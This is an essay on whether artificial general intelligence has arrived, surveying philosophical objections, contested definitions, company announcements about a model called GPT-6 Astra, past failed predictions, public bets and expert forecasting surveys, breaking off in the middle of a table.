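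Searle believed that machines could think, because he regarded the brain as a machine. He allowed that an artificial device with the same causal powers as the brain might think too. He denied only that running the right program would be enough for thought.

This argument does not imply that a machine will fail at any task, because Searle assumes that the answers are as good as a native speaker's. In 1999 he applied the same reasoning to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that had beaten the world chess champion Garry Kasparov two years earlier. Someone who carried out a chess program by hand might not know that the symbols stood for chess pieces, but the moves would be just as good. A computer's test results would therefore neither confirm nor refute Searle's view.

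Searle also compared a computer's thinking to a simulated rainstorm, which leaves nobody wet. But a simulated pocket calculator produces the correct sum, and a contract is binding whether or not its drafter understood it. Searle may be right that a computer would lack human-like intelligence, but it could still perform at a human level, which is all that most definitions of AGI require.

### The octopus on the cable

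The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller told a similar story in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), but theirs does predict failures. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

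The octopus handles small talk well. When A invents a coconut catapult and asks for B's opinion, it can get by with praise. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon with them. The octopus can't help because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning, which they defined as the link between words and what a speaker intends to convey. They also gave GPT-2 a plea for help against a bear, and its answers were useless.

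Current models can give sensible advice about bears, probably because their training text includes many camping guides and discussions of bear attacks. The octopus had only the messages of two people who had never discussed the subject. With the same text as the models, it could have told A to back away slowly. The story shows how hard it is to talk usefully about a subject one has never come across, but people have that problem too.

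Bender and Koller could answer that their argument doesn't cover today's models, since many also learn from pictures, from running code and from people's ratings of their answers. If so, the argument gives no reason to think AGI is unattainable.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, takes nearly the opposite view of language. He told Musser that predicting the next word requires considerable knowledge of the world, so a machine that masters language gains a much broader ability. A person who loses the ability to speak after brain damage may still be able to play chess or do mathematics, but Agüera y Arcas says that language and reasoning are not cleanly separated in language models.

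### Does AGI name a definite goal?

Bender also objects to the goal itself. In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) argue that the term has no precise meaning and that people define it to suit their own economic arrangements. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has said he has no "one-sentence, pithy definition", while a leaked agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI defined AGI as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit. Hanna and Bender add that promises of AGI have helped to justify Stargate, a vast American data-centre project, and attempts to limit regulation.

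The profit test is a good example of what they dislike. A highly capable system would fail it if its makers gave the system away, and a narrow system might pass by writing very effective advertisements. But a term can serve someone's interests and still have a useful meaning. Car makers profit from calling their cars "safe", for example, and crash tests still measure how well a car protects the people inside.

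Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues more broadly that even "AI" does not refer to a coherent set of technologies. In Bender's account, it began as a marketing term that John McCarthy and three colleagues chose in the 1950s to tie together several different problems in a funding proposal. It now covers programs that predict protein shapes, recommend products and match photographs of faces. Bender argues that the shared name makes these separate systems, which engineers built for separate purposes, seem like a single thing that can learn flexibly.

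This is a fair warning about face matchers and protein predictors, but it fits the leading language models less well. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) describes an OpenAI demonstration in which a single model, GPT-6 Astra, formatted a legal contract, built a 3D game and booked a tennis court. OpenAI says the model can also lay out a circuit board and draft a tax return. Fried cautions that it remains to be seen how reliably Astra does such things outside a demonstration, but nobody built it separately for each of these jobs.

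*The Relativity of AGI* gives a mathematical version of the complaint about definitions. Suppose there are only two tasks, drafting contracts and repairing pipes. A machine succeeds with 95% of contracts but only 20% of pipes, while a person succeeds with 80% of each. Their overall success rates depend on how often each task comes up:

| Contracts | Pipes | Machine's success rate | Person's success rate |
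| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 10% | 87.5% | 80% |
| 80% | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| 50% | 50% | 57.5% | 80% |
| 10% | 90% | 27.5% | 80% |

The machine is the same in every row, but it does better than the person if contracts make up more than 80% of the work and worse if they make up less. The paper proves its general result with the two most extreme mixes, one containing only a task the machine does well and the other only a task it does badly.

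The paper concludes that predicting a date for AGI is a category error unless the forecaster specifies the mix of tasks and how to score them. This is correct, but forecasters can easily meet the condition by naming a published test or the mix of jobs in a particular country. The paper also says that human competence depends on the mix of tasks, yet employers can still tell good lawyers from bad ones.

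The paper also claims that "arbitrarily small" changes in the mix of tasks can make a system stop being an AGI, but it doesn't prove this. If the standard allows a system to fail 5% of tasks, the proof requires a change of more than 5%. Suppose a system fails 2% of its tasks, and 1% of its work is then replaced by tasks it can never do. It now fails just under 3%, so it still passes. A smaller change would matter only if the system was already close to the limit.

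### Standards that move

Unless people fix the standard for AGI in advance, they can raise it each time a machine meets it. The computer scientist Larry Tesler described this habit as "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." Musser reports that researchers redrew the boundary between people and machines after programs won at chess and Go, and again after chatbots appeared.

There is sometimes a good reason to raise the standard for AGI. Many people used to think that a machine would need general intelligence to play chess like a grandmaster. Deep Blue did it mainly by searching through enormous numbers of positions, and it could do almost nothing else. This showed that chess was a poor test of general intelligence, so it made sense to drop it. Raising the standard is harder to defend if nobody can say what was wrong with the old one, or if most people would fail the new one.

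A definition of AGI can also keep its rule fixed while the tasks change. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, proposed in 2024 that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. In 2026 researchers could still find such tasks, but they did not stay hard for long, as the scores on ARC-AGI-3 and Humanity's Last Exam showed.

People can lower the standard too. Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig announced in 2023 that AGI was already here, because language models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas separates generality from level of ability, so he counts the first large language models as general even though they were barely articulate, and a pocket calculator as narrow even though it is superhuman at arithmetic. This use of the term is coherent, but it makes AGI a much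 smaller achievement than most people have in mind.

Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do from far less reading. By this standard, a machine that could do every job in the world would still not qualify if it had needed too much reading to learn how.

### Announcements that AGI has arrived

In August 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Silicon Valley's "AGI fever" was breaking. Four months later, in the interview *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s Plan to Win* (Kantrowitz, 2025), Altman suggested that AGI had already happened. According to Windows Central, he said it had been a mistake never to define AGI, and proposed agreeing that it "kinda went whooshing by" and moving on to superintelligence. OpenAI's charter had in fact contained a definition since 2018, but no test for whether a system met it.

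OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was more direct when the company released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. "I think we're there," he told reporters, though he left readers to decide for themselves (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). He had once expected AGI to come in one big moment, but now thought it had come in bits and pieces, and he regarded Astra's ability to use a computer as a possible start of the AGI era (Fortune, 2026).

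When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). He also said that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract. The commentator Tech Trenches explains that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft had depended partly on AGI until the companies amended their agreement in April 2026. So by September, OpenAI could use the word without starting a dispute over those payments.

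Three days after the release, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted that "AGI has arrived". TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* notes that this was his second such declaration that year. Nvidia had an obvious interest, since OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and was due to get 400,000 more (Revell 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*).

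The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", according to *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester. Forrester thinks Marcus asks too much. Marcus helped develop the definition that Hendrycks and colleagues published, but he has also made a bet that uses ten other requirements, and Forrester says several of these look more like superintelligence.

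Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked in the Australian magazine Information Age what "generally smarter than humans", another of OpenAI's definitions, could mean: "Which humans? Smarter at what?" Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told the magazine he was sure that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Brockman had publicised Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, but the organisation behind the test said it was "not claiming that it is AGI".

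Walsh will probably not have to eat his hat, because a machine would only have to fail at one thing people can do. But a professor of law may also lose to an eight-year-old at a computer game or at learning an accent. A machine that fails at something trivial doesn't match people at everything, which is the standard Walsh had in mind, but the failure is weak evidence about whether it matches them at most things.

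Altman called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", though he also thought it was "sort of" here. Walsh agreed with the description but said the term was still useful to OpenAI, which needed to achieve AGI to keep raising money.

The most serious case that AGI had arrived came from academics with no model to launch. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in Nature, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answered yes. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that "by reasonable standards" some artificial systems are generally intelligent. They assume that people have general intelligence and argue that machines should be compared with them fairly. A person can be intelligent without speaking Mandarin or knowing any chemistry, so similar gaps should not disqualify a machine.

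*Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?* (2026) also criticises theories that are revised after each AI success to predict failure just beyond it. According to notes on the comment, it describes this as "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism".

Their evidence concerns what machines do, so a follower of Searle could accept it all and still deny that the machines think. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026) object on different grounds in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, arguing that comparing AI with individuals is misleading because human intelligence is "social, embodied and collective". A surgeon, for example, depends on nurses, instrument makers and centuries of other people's research. But most definitions of AGI compare a machine with one person, who also benefits from what others have discovered. The objection may be a good reason to doubt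 that AI will soon surpass humanity, but not to deny that a machine can match a surgeon.

### Giving AGI a score

A numerical score makes such disputes easier to settle and shows progress much more clearly than an announcement could. Hendrycks and colleagues published one in October 2025, two months before Altman's interview. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5 scored 57%.

The total depends partly on how much each ability counts. GPT-5 got no marks for storing new long-term memories, which counts for 10% of the total. If that counted for 30% and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5's total would fall from 57% to 44%.

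However, a system with full marks in every ability scores 100% whatever the weights. The weights therefore affect how far a system appears to be from the threshold Hendrycks and colleagues set, but not the threshold itself. The disadvantage of their standard is that one small weakness disqualifies a system, and many well-educated adults would probably drop a mark somewhere.

OpenAI made its own five-level scale in 2024 (Fortune, 2024). From lowest to highest, the levels are chatbots, systems that can reason, systems that can act for a user, systems that can help invent things, and systems that can do the work of a whole organisation. OpenAI published no thresholds for these levels, so it could largely decide for itself when it had reached one.

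### Can AGI always be distant?

The answer to whether AGI had arrived by the end of 2026 depends heavily on the standard:

| Standard | Who proposed or used it | Has a machine met it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It does things nobody directly trained it to do | Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Yes, by 2023 |
| It is generally intelligent on a fair comparison with people | Chen and colleagues | Yes, by February 2026 |
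| It seems to qualify, in one's own judgement | Brockman | Yes, in September 2026 |
| It can generate $100 billion in profit | Microsoft and OpenAI | Not so far |
| It scores 100% across ten mental abilities | Hendrycks and colleagues | Not GPT-5, which scored 57% |
| Nobody can find tasks that are easy for people but hard for it | Chollet | Not so far |

The definition of fusion gain leaves much less room for choice than the definition of AGI. People can disagree about which energy to count as input, but once they have chosen, measurements determine whether a shot at NIF achieved gain. In the same week, Huang considered Astra an AGI and Walsh did not, though they were not disputing any measurement.

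This lets a sceptic keep AGI "always distant" by adding a new requirement whenever a machine meets the old one. A company can just as easily declare that its new product is AGI. Forecasters can tell whether AGI is getting closer only if they keep using the same test, even when the results embarrass one side.

Walsh's promise to eat his hat could become a test of this kind. He would need to choose the eight-year-olds' tasks in advance, have some eight-year-olds try them, and say how many Astra may fail before he has to keep the promise.

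## How earlier claims that machines never could have fared

In 1950 Turing listed some claims that he often heard from sceptics, including that no machine would ever have a sense of humour, learn from experience, use words properly or fall in love. People seldom gave reasons for these claims, he wrote, and he suspected they were generalising from the machines they had seen, which were ugly and each good for only one purpose.

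Later sceptics were often more specific. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter thought that only a program with general intelligence would beat everyone at chess, and that it might get bored and ask to talk about poetry. The astrophysicist Piet Hut told The New York Times that it might take a century for a computer to beat people at Go. The roboticist Rodney Brooks keeps a long list of his own predictions, most recently in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes a prediction by Gary Marcus.

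| Who said it | What machines would not do | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People Turing had heard, 1950 | "do something really new" | Wrong by May 2026, when an AI model disproved Erdős's conjecture |
| People Turing had heard, 1950 | "make some one fall in love with it" | Wrong by the early 2020s, when some users fell in love with chatbots |
| People Turing had heard, 1950 | "enjoy strawberries and cream" | Unknown, because nobody has a test for it |
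| Bar-Hillel, 1960 | Work out which kind of pen a toy box is in, with any "existing or imaginable program" | Wrong by the early 2020s |
| Dreyfus, 1965 | Get much further, since "the boundary may be near" | Wrong, though progress was slow for years |
| Hofstadter, 1979 | Beat everyone at chess while being "exclusively chess players" | Wrong in 1997 |
| Hut, 1997 | Beat people at Go for perhaps "a hundred years" | Wrong in 2016 |
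| LeCun, 2022 | Learn from text alone that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table | Wrong by 2023 |
| Marcus, 2025 | Do more than four of ten listed tasks with one system by the end of 2025 | Right, by his own account |
| Brooks, 2018 | Have dexterous hands "generally available" before 2030 | Still stands |
| Brooks, 2018 | Seem "as intelligent, as attentive, and as faithful, as a dog" before 2048 | Still stands |
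| Brooks, 2018 | Understand people as a six-year-old does before 2050 | Still stands |

Turing's diagnosis fits several of the failures. In 1997 someone who had studied Go for a few months could beat the best programs, so a forecast of a century seemed reasonable. But AlphaGo, which won in 2016, had learned from human games and from playing itself, and earlier programs had not done either successfully. LeCun argued that nobody writes down what happens to objects on tables. That may be true of the exact case, but people have written a lot about spilt drinks, trays and trains, and language models evidently learned enough from it.

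Most of the claims that still stand are about robots or about what goes on inside a machine. Turing thought someone might make a machine enjoy strawberries and cream, but that any attempt "would be idiotic".

### Dreyfus at the chessboard

In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Dreyfus mocked the forecast in his 1965 report, pointing out that no program could yet play even amateur chess. The New Yorker joined in the following year with an item about a ten-year-old who had beaten the leading program.

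Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, then arranged a game between Dreyfus and a new program, Richard Greenblatt's Mac Hack. Dreyfus lost, and a bulletin of the Association for Computing Machinery ran a headline that ended "But the Machine Can Beat Dreyfus". Dreyfus complained that he had never said a computer would not play chess. He seems to have been right on that narrow point, and Simon's forecast was 30 years early.

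Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, are less forgiving of the report as a whole. They think it strongly suggests that AI had a limit, whatever Dreyfus said later. Still, they call many of its predictions astonishingly far-sighted. Dreyfus correctly expected the optimism of 1965 to fade, saw that ambiguous language would defeat the programs of the time, and was often "right for the right reasons". His main mistake was pushing his conclusions to extremes, because he did not foresee that researchers would find new methods for the problems he had identified.

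Armstrong and colleagues also asked whether anyone could have known this in 1965. They thought not, since Dreyfus was an outsider with no expertise in AI who contradicted nearly everyone in the field. The plan for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, another of their five cases, came from people with much better credentials, including Claude Shannon, who founded information theory. They divided the problem into sensible parts and hoped that ten people could make a significant advance on language, abstraction or self-improvement in one summer. Armstrong and colleagues say this wildly wrong estimate would have seemed the most reliable one available.

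Part of the explanation is that experts judge well when they quickly find out whether they were right. Someone who says that AGI will never exist may wait a lifetime without finding out. Armstrong and colleagues therefore try to extract testable predictions even from philosophical arguments, while admitting that the philosophers might disown them. From Lucas's argument they get the prediction that self-reference will cause problems for advanced AI. From Searle's Chinese room they get two that bear on how to build AI:

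- Programs that only manipulate labelled symbols, such as "red" and "block", will not lead to AI.
- A team that builds AI out of brain-like parts is more likely to succeed than a team that programs an ordinary computer.

They counted the prediction about labelled symbols as correct and thought it too early to judge the one about brain-like parts. By the end of 2026 the second prediction looked wrong, because the leading models ran on ordinary silicon chips. Self-reference had not noticeably held AI back either.

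Armstrong and colleagues also distinguish grind from insight. People can estimate fairly well how long a known kind of work will take, but not when someone will have a new idea. They gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem whose solution nobody could date. Twelve years later, *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (Braverman, 2026) listed the generalised version among the problems that AI had solved. If AGI also depends on new ideas, nobody has good grounds for saying that it is a century away or that it will arrive next year.

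### Brooks marks his own predictions

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel. In most of them, he named a year before which something would not happen. He promised to review the predictions every year until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concluded that they had held up well and that he had been slightly too optimistic, although many readers had thought him very pessimistic. For example, he had expected tourist flights to the edge of space to run more than once a week by 2026, but they do not run that often.

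In mid-2026 he scored seven more predictions, some of them early. He had predicted that no robot would help elderly people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, before 2028. Nobody had yet shown a robot that could do even one of these reliably, so he marked himself correct 18 months early. Nineteen predictions remained open, including five events that he does not expect before 2050.

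He judges some of his other predictions more generously. He predicted that the "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts language models as fulfilling this prediction, though he admits he had no idea it would be them. But language models are deep learning, so a stricter judge might mark the prediction wrong.

Brooks also predicted that before 2032 no driverless taxi service in a major American city would let passengers choose any pick-up and drop-off point, even within a limited area. Waymo appears to offer this already. Brooks objects that its cars rely on remote staff, and on gig workers who close doors passengers leave open. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, so many cars sent staff requests for help at dark traffic lights that waiting cars blocked junctions. He has a separate verdict, "hemming and hawing", for cases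 like this. His objection is reasonable if the prediction was about machines that need no help, but passengers can already take most of the journeys he thought would be unavailable until 2032.

Armstrong and colleagues give a good reason to be wary when forecasters grade their own predictions. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and AI optimist, commissioned reviews of his predictions for 2009, and one review found 102 of 108 correct. When nine volunteers assessed 172 statements from his 1999 book, they judged only 42% true or weakly true. Brooks also grades his own predictions, but he publishes his original wording beside each verdict, so readers can check his grading.

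"No earlier than" predictions also have a built-in advantage. If something has a 10% chance of happening each year, a sceptic who says every January that it will not happen that year will usually be right, yet there is a 52% chance that it will happen within seven years. *2025 in AI predictions* marks as false a forecast that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Problem in 2025. The Millennium Problems are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), a different OpenAI model produced a proof for one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, in September 2026.

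### Marcus's bet with Brundage

Marcus has offered several bets. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) challenged Musk over the future of AI in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*. Two years later, in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, Marcus publicised a larger offer against Musk's guess that AI would be smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025. Musk does not seem to have accepted either offer.

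Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, did accept a bet. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed the terms on 30 December 2024. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of these ten tasks by the end of 2027:

1. Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes.
2. Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text.
3. Write engaging obituaries without inventing facts.
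4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for someone who is not an expert.
7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books.
8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays.
9. Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries.
10. Translate proofs from ordinary mathematical papers into a form that a computer can check.

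The loser of the bet gives money to a charity of the winner's choice: $20,000 if Brundage loses, or $2,000 if Marcus does. At those odds, Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even. The forecasting website Metaculus listed his chance as 17% in January 2025 (*Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*).

The bet sets a higher standard than most definitions of AGI. Brundage would lose if a machine did seven of the tasks perfectly but could not write a Pulitzer-calibre book or an Oscar-calibre screenplay, or make a Nobel-calibre discovery, though hardly any human can do those three things either. So a win for Marcus would not show that AGI had failed to arrive, but both men agree that a win for Brundage would be strong evidence that AI had become general.

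Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* on 3 September that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten tasks. That may be true under their exact terms, but some now look close to being achieved. The amended tenth task requires 20 successes on 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. AI agents have since translated far longer proofs, including the classification of finite simple groups, although nobody appears to have run the 20-paper test.

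ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made up of puzzle games, provides evidence on the video-game task. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that these runs cost $26,098 and $18,817 respectively. People cost far less, at about $13 per game attempted, but the bet allows roughly $1 million of computing per task. Marcus can fairly reply that commercial video games are much larger than these puzzles and often need quick reactions.

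The Navier–Stokes proof might count towards the ninth task if the judges accept mathematics as science. However, the AGI Society points out that a stronger internal model found the proof, while Astra only formalised and verified it. That matters because the bet does not allow ten separate systems to do one task each.

In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus reports that 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 were correct, and predicts that AGI will not arrive in 2026 or 2027. His record on short-term predictions is good, though he too scores his own predictions, and his score benefits from predicting that things will not happen soon.

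### Atomic energy and aeroplanes

Sceptics have been wrong about other technologies too. In 1962 the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke proposed what people now call his first law, which says that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something impossible is very probably wrong. Yudkowsky used historical cases to make a related point in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, and the philosopher Toby Ord repeated three of them in his book *The Precipice* (2020):

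- In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of harnessing atomic energy "moonshine". The next morning, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.
- In 1939 Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility". In 1942 he supervised the first one in a reactor.
- In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that people would not fly for 50 years. The two of them flew in 1903.

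Yudkowsky concluded that AGI could look distant to most people until it exists. If inventors themselves can think their invention is decades away two years before they build it, people who know less about the work will be even more surprised.

In a reply to both writers, *Failures in technology forecasting?*, Michael Aird (2020) agrees with much of what they conclude but finds their cases weaker than they sound. Szilard looked for a way to release atomic energy partly because Rutherford's confidence annoyed him, so the timing was not a coincidence. When asked what he meant by "remote", Fermi said ten per cent, and events given that probability should happen one time in ten. The only evidence for Wright's 1901 prediction is a speech he gave in 1908. He may have misremembered or embellished the prediction, or he may have made it on a bad day.

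Commenters on Aird's essay defended the cases. One argued that a forecast which provokes someone into disproving it is an excellent example of how unpredictable technology is. Another pointed out that people who hear "remote possibility" will not think of ten per cent, so an expert whose private estimate is sound can still mislead the public. These are good replies about Rutherford and Fermi, but the Wright story remains weak.

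Aird also notes that nuclear weapons surprised people partly because governments kept the work secret, whereas AI research in 2020 was mostly open. It has since become less open. When OpenAI released a batch of mathematical results in October 2026, Marcus (2026) complained in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* that the company had revealed almost nothing about the unreleased model or its failure rate.

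Aird's objection about selection is harder to answer. Ord and Yudkowsky wanted to show that experts make mistakes, so they chose cases in which experts had been wrong. If experts had declared 1,000 technologies impossible or remote and been right 99% of the time, there would still be ten mistakes to choose from, more than enough for an essay. Famous mistakes about AI are selected in the same way. Few people would quote Hofstadter's sentence about chess if Deep Blue had lost every match.

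One can just as easily choose cases in which the sceptics were right. In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would stop examining perpetual motion machines and attempts to square the circle, trisect an angle or double a cube with ruler and compasses. It had no proof that any of these was impossible. Mathematicians later proved the three constructions impossible, and physicists found that energy is conserved, which rules out a machine that produces energy from nothing.

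The claim that perpetual motion is impossible has lasted because it depends on a well-tested law that applies to every machine. As Armstrong and colleagues put it, the conservation of energy amounts to a prediction about every such machine ever made. Claims based on the failures of known methods are much less secure. Alchemists failed to turn lead into gold, and chemists were right that no chemical reaction could do it. But in 2025 physicists at CERN reported that near misses between lead nuclei had produced gold, though far too little to sell. Dreyfus, who compared AI research to alchemy, was likewise mostly right about the methods of his time but overconfident about what would come after them.

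### Claims that name no task

Failed predictions count most heavily against new claims of the same kind. Someone who says that no machine will ever write a good novel may be right, but people once said much the same about conversation and original mathematics. The new claim needs a reason that would not have applied equally well to the tasks machines have since mastered.

The record provides much less evidence about claims that name no task. Bruce Edmonds, for example, argued from the "no free lunch" theorems that no intelligence can outperform every other in all circumstances. Armstrong and colleagues accept this but observe that it would still allow a program to outperform every person in every situation a person will ever meet. Likewise, a machine's successes could not refute Searle's claim that a computer understands nothing. Neither claim helps much in predicting what machines will be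 able to do.

A sceptic can also name a task as a test for AI, then drop it and name another. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that 20 years ago even cautious computer scientists would have agreed to panic when AI agents broke out of containment or solved Millennium Problems. He complains that some now say nobody ever doubted AI could do these things, and ask to be told when it does something else.

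Sceptics are sometimes right to stop treating a task as a test of general intelligence once a machine masters it. They were right to do so with chess after Deep Blue, and the same may be true of Go or of proving theorems. But a sceptic who does this with every task that a machine masters will eventually have to say that no task requires general intelligence. A machine without general intelligence could then do everything that people do, so lacking it would matter little.

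## What forecasters expect and how their dates have moved

Optimists about AI have a poor record too. In 1965 Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work a man can do". He had already forecast a computer chess champion by 1967. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI research, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him, but sceptics still cite both forecasts.

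In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions that gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. That fits the fusion joke quite well. A wait of about 20 years is short enough to excite people, but by the time it ends they may have forgotten who made the forecast.

Armstrong and Sotala also found that experts and non-experts gave similar dates, which made expertise seem irrelevant. But grouping all the experts together hid a difference among them. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, later divided such predictions into finer categories and found that people who worked on AGI expected it much sooner than other AI researchers did. People who choose to work on AGI presumably tend to think it is feasible, so their early dates partly reflect who enters the field.

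The 95 predictions also came from people who had chosen to publish a date. Someone who had no idea when AGI would arrive had little reason to publish one. A survey can reduce this problem by asking everyone in a group the same question.

### What AI researchers expect

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. They asked when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answers were around 2040 to 2050 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance.

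Respondents could also tick "never". Of the 170, 28 ticked it for the 90% chance, seven for the 50% chance and two for the 10% chance. Someone who ticked "never" only for the 90% chance may still think AGI is more likely than not. Only the two who ticked it for the 10% chance came close to believing that AGI is unattainable.

These 170 were not typical AI researchers. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that only 29 of them came from a list of the 100 most cited authors in AI, while 72 had attended a conference on AGI. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni surveyed fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), who were much more sceptical. Of the 80 who replied, a quarter said superintelligence would never arrive. But superintelligence is a higher standard than AGI, and respondents had only four answers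 to choose from, one of which was "never".

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led a series of larger surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the first, which went to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 21% replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) compares it with the 2022 and 2023 rounds. Grace and her colleagues asked some respondents when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and others when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both standards are higher than most definitions of AGI, because the machines have to outperform people.

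| Survey | Respondents | Even chance for all tasks | Even chance for all jobs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The gap between the last two columns is strange. A job consists of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every job, yet researchers expect the automation of every job about 70 years later. Grace and her colleagues cannot fully explain this. Before answering the question about jobs, the respondents who got it had to consider lorry drivers, surgeons and other particular workers, which may have made automation seem harder. In an earlier version of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest that respondents may also have thought of physical work or, despite instructions not to, of whether employers would adopt the machines.

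The format of the question also affects the dates. Half the respondents to the 2023 survey gave the year in which they thought the chance would reach 50%, which put the all-tasks date 17 years away. The other half gave the chance for fixed years, such as 20 years ahead, which put it 34 years away. The published date of 2047 combines both sets of answers.

Few people have a precise date in mind, so they work one out when asked, and the question affects the answer they reach. This can happen even when researchers answer carefully, and it makes the figure of 2047 much less exact than it looks. Anyone who cites either 2047 or 2116 as evidence of how close AGI is should also cite the other.

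AI Impacts ran a fourth round of its survey in December 2024, with over 1,000 researchers. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, reports that the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Problem, in about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). In 2023 the answer was 27 years, or 2050. If the two figures are comparable, the expected date slipped by about four years in 14 months. OpenAI's model produced its proof for the Navier–Stokes problem 21 months after the survey, and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed two months later.

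Sceptics often cite another survey, which an AAAI panel published in March 2025. Of 475 respondents, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Like LeCun's complaint, this is a claim about present methods, so it is compatible with an even chance of AGI by 2047. It is also unclear what counts as scaling up. Since the survey, developers have enlarged their models, but they have also changed how they train them and let them work as agents.

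### Forecasters with a track record

AI researchers know the technology but may have little practice at forecasting. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for both experts and superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts. One question asked when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. The median forecast was 2030 among experts and 2035 among superforecasters. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard in 2025, with 35 points out of 42, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026).

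The experts' date was therefore five years too late, and the superforecasters' date was ten years too late. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* also reports that both groups underestimated progress on three standard tests, including one in competition mathematics.

The institute now runs a regular panel. In April and May 2026 it asked about a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all the tasks in every desk job, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports these median answers:

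| | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
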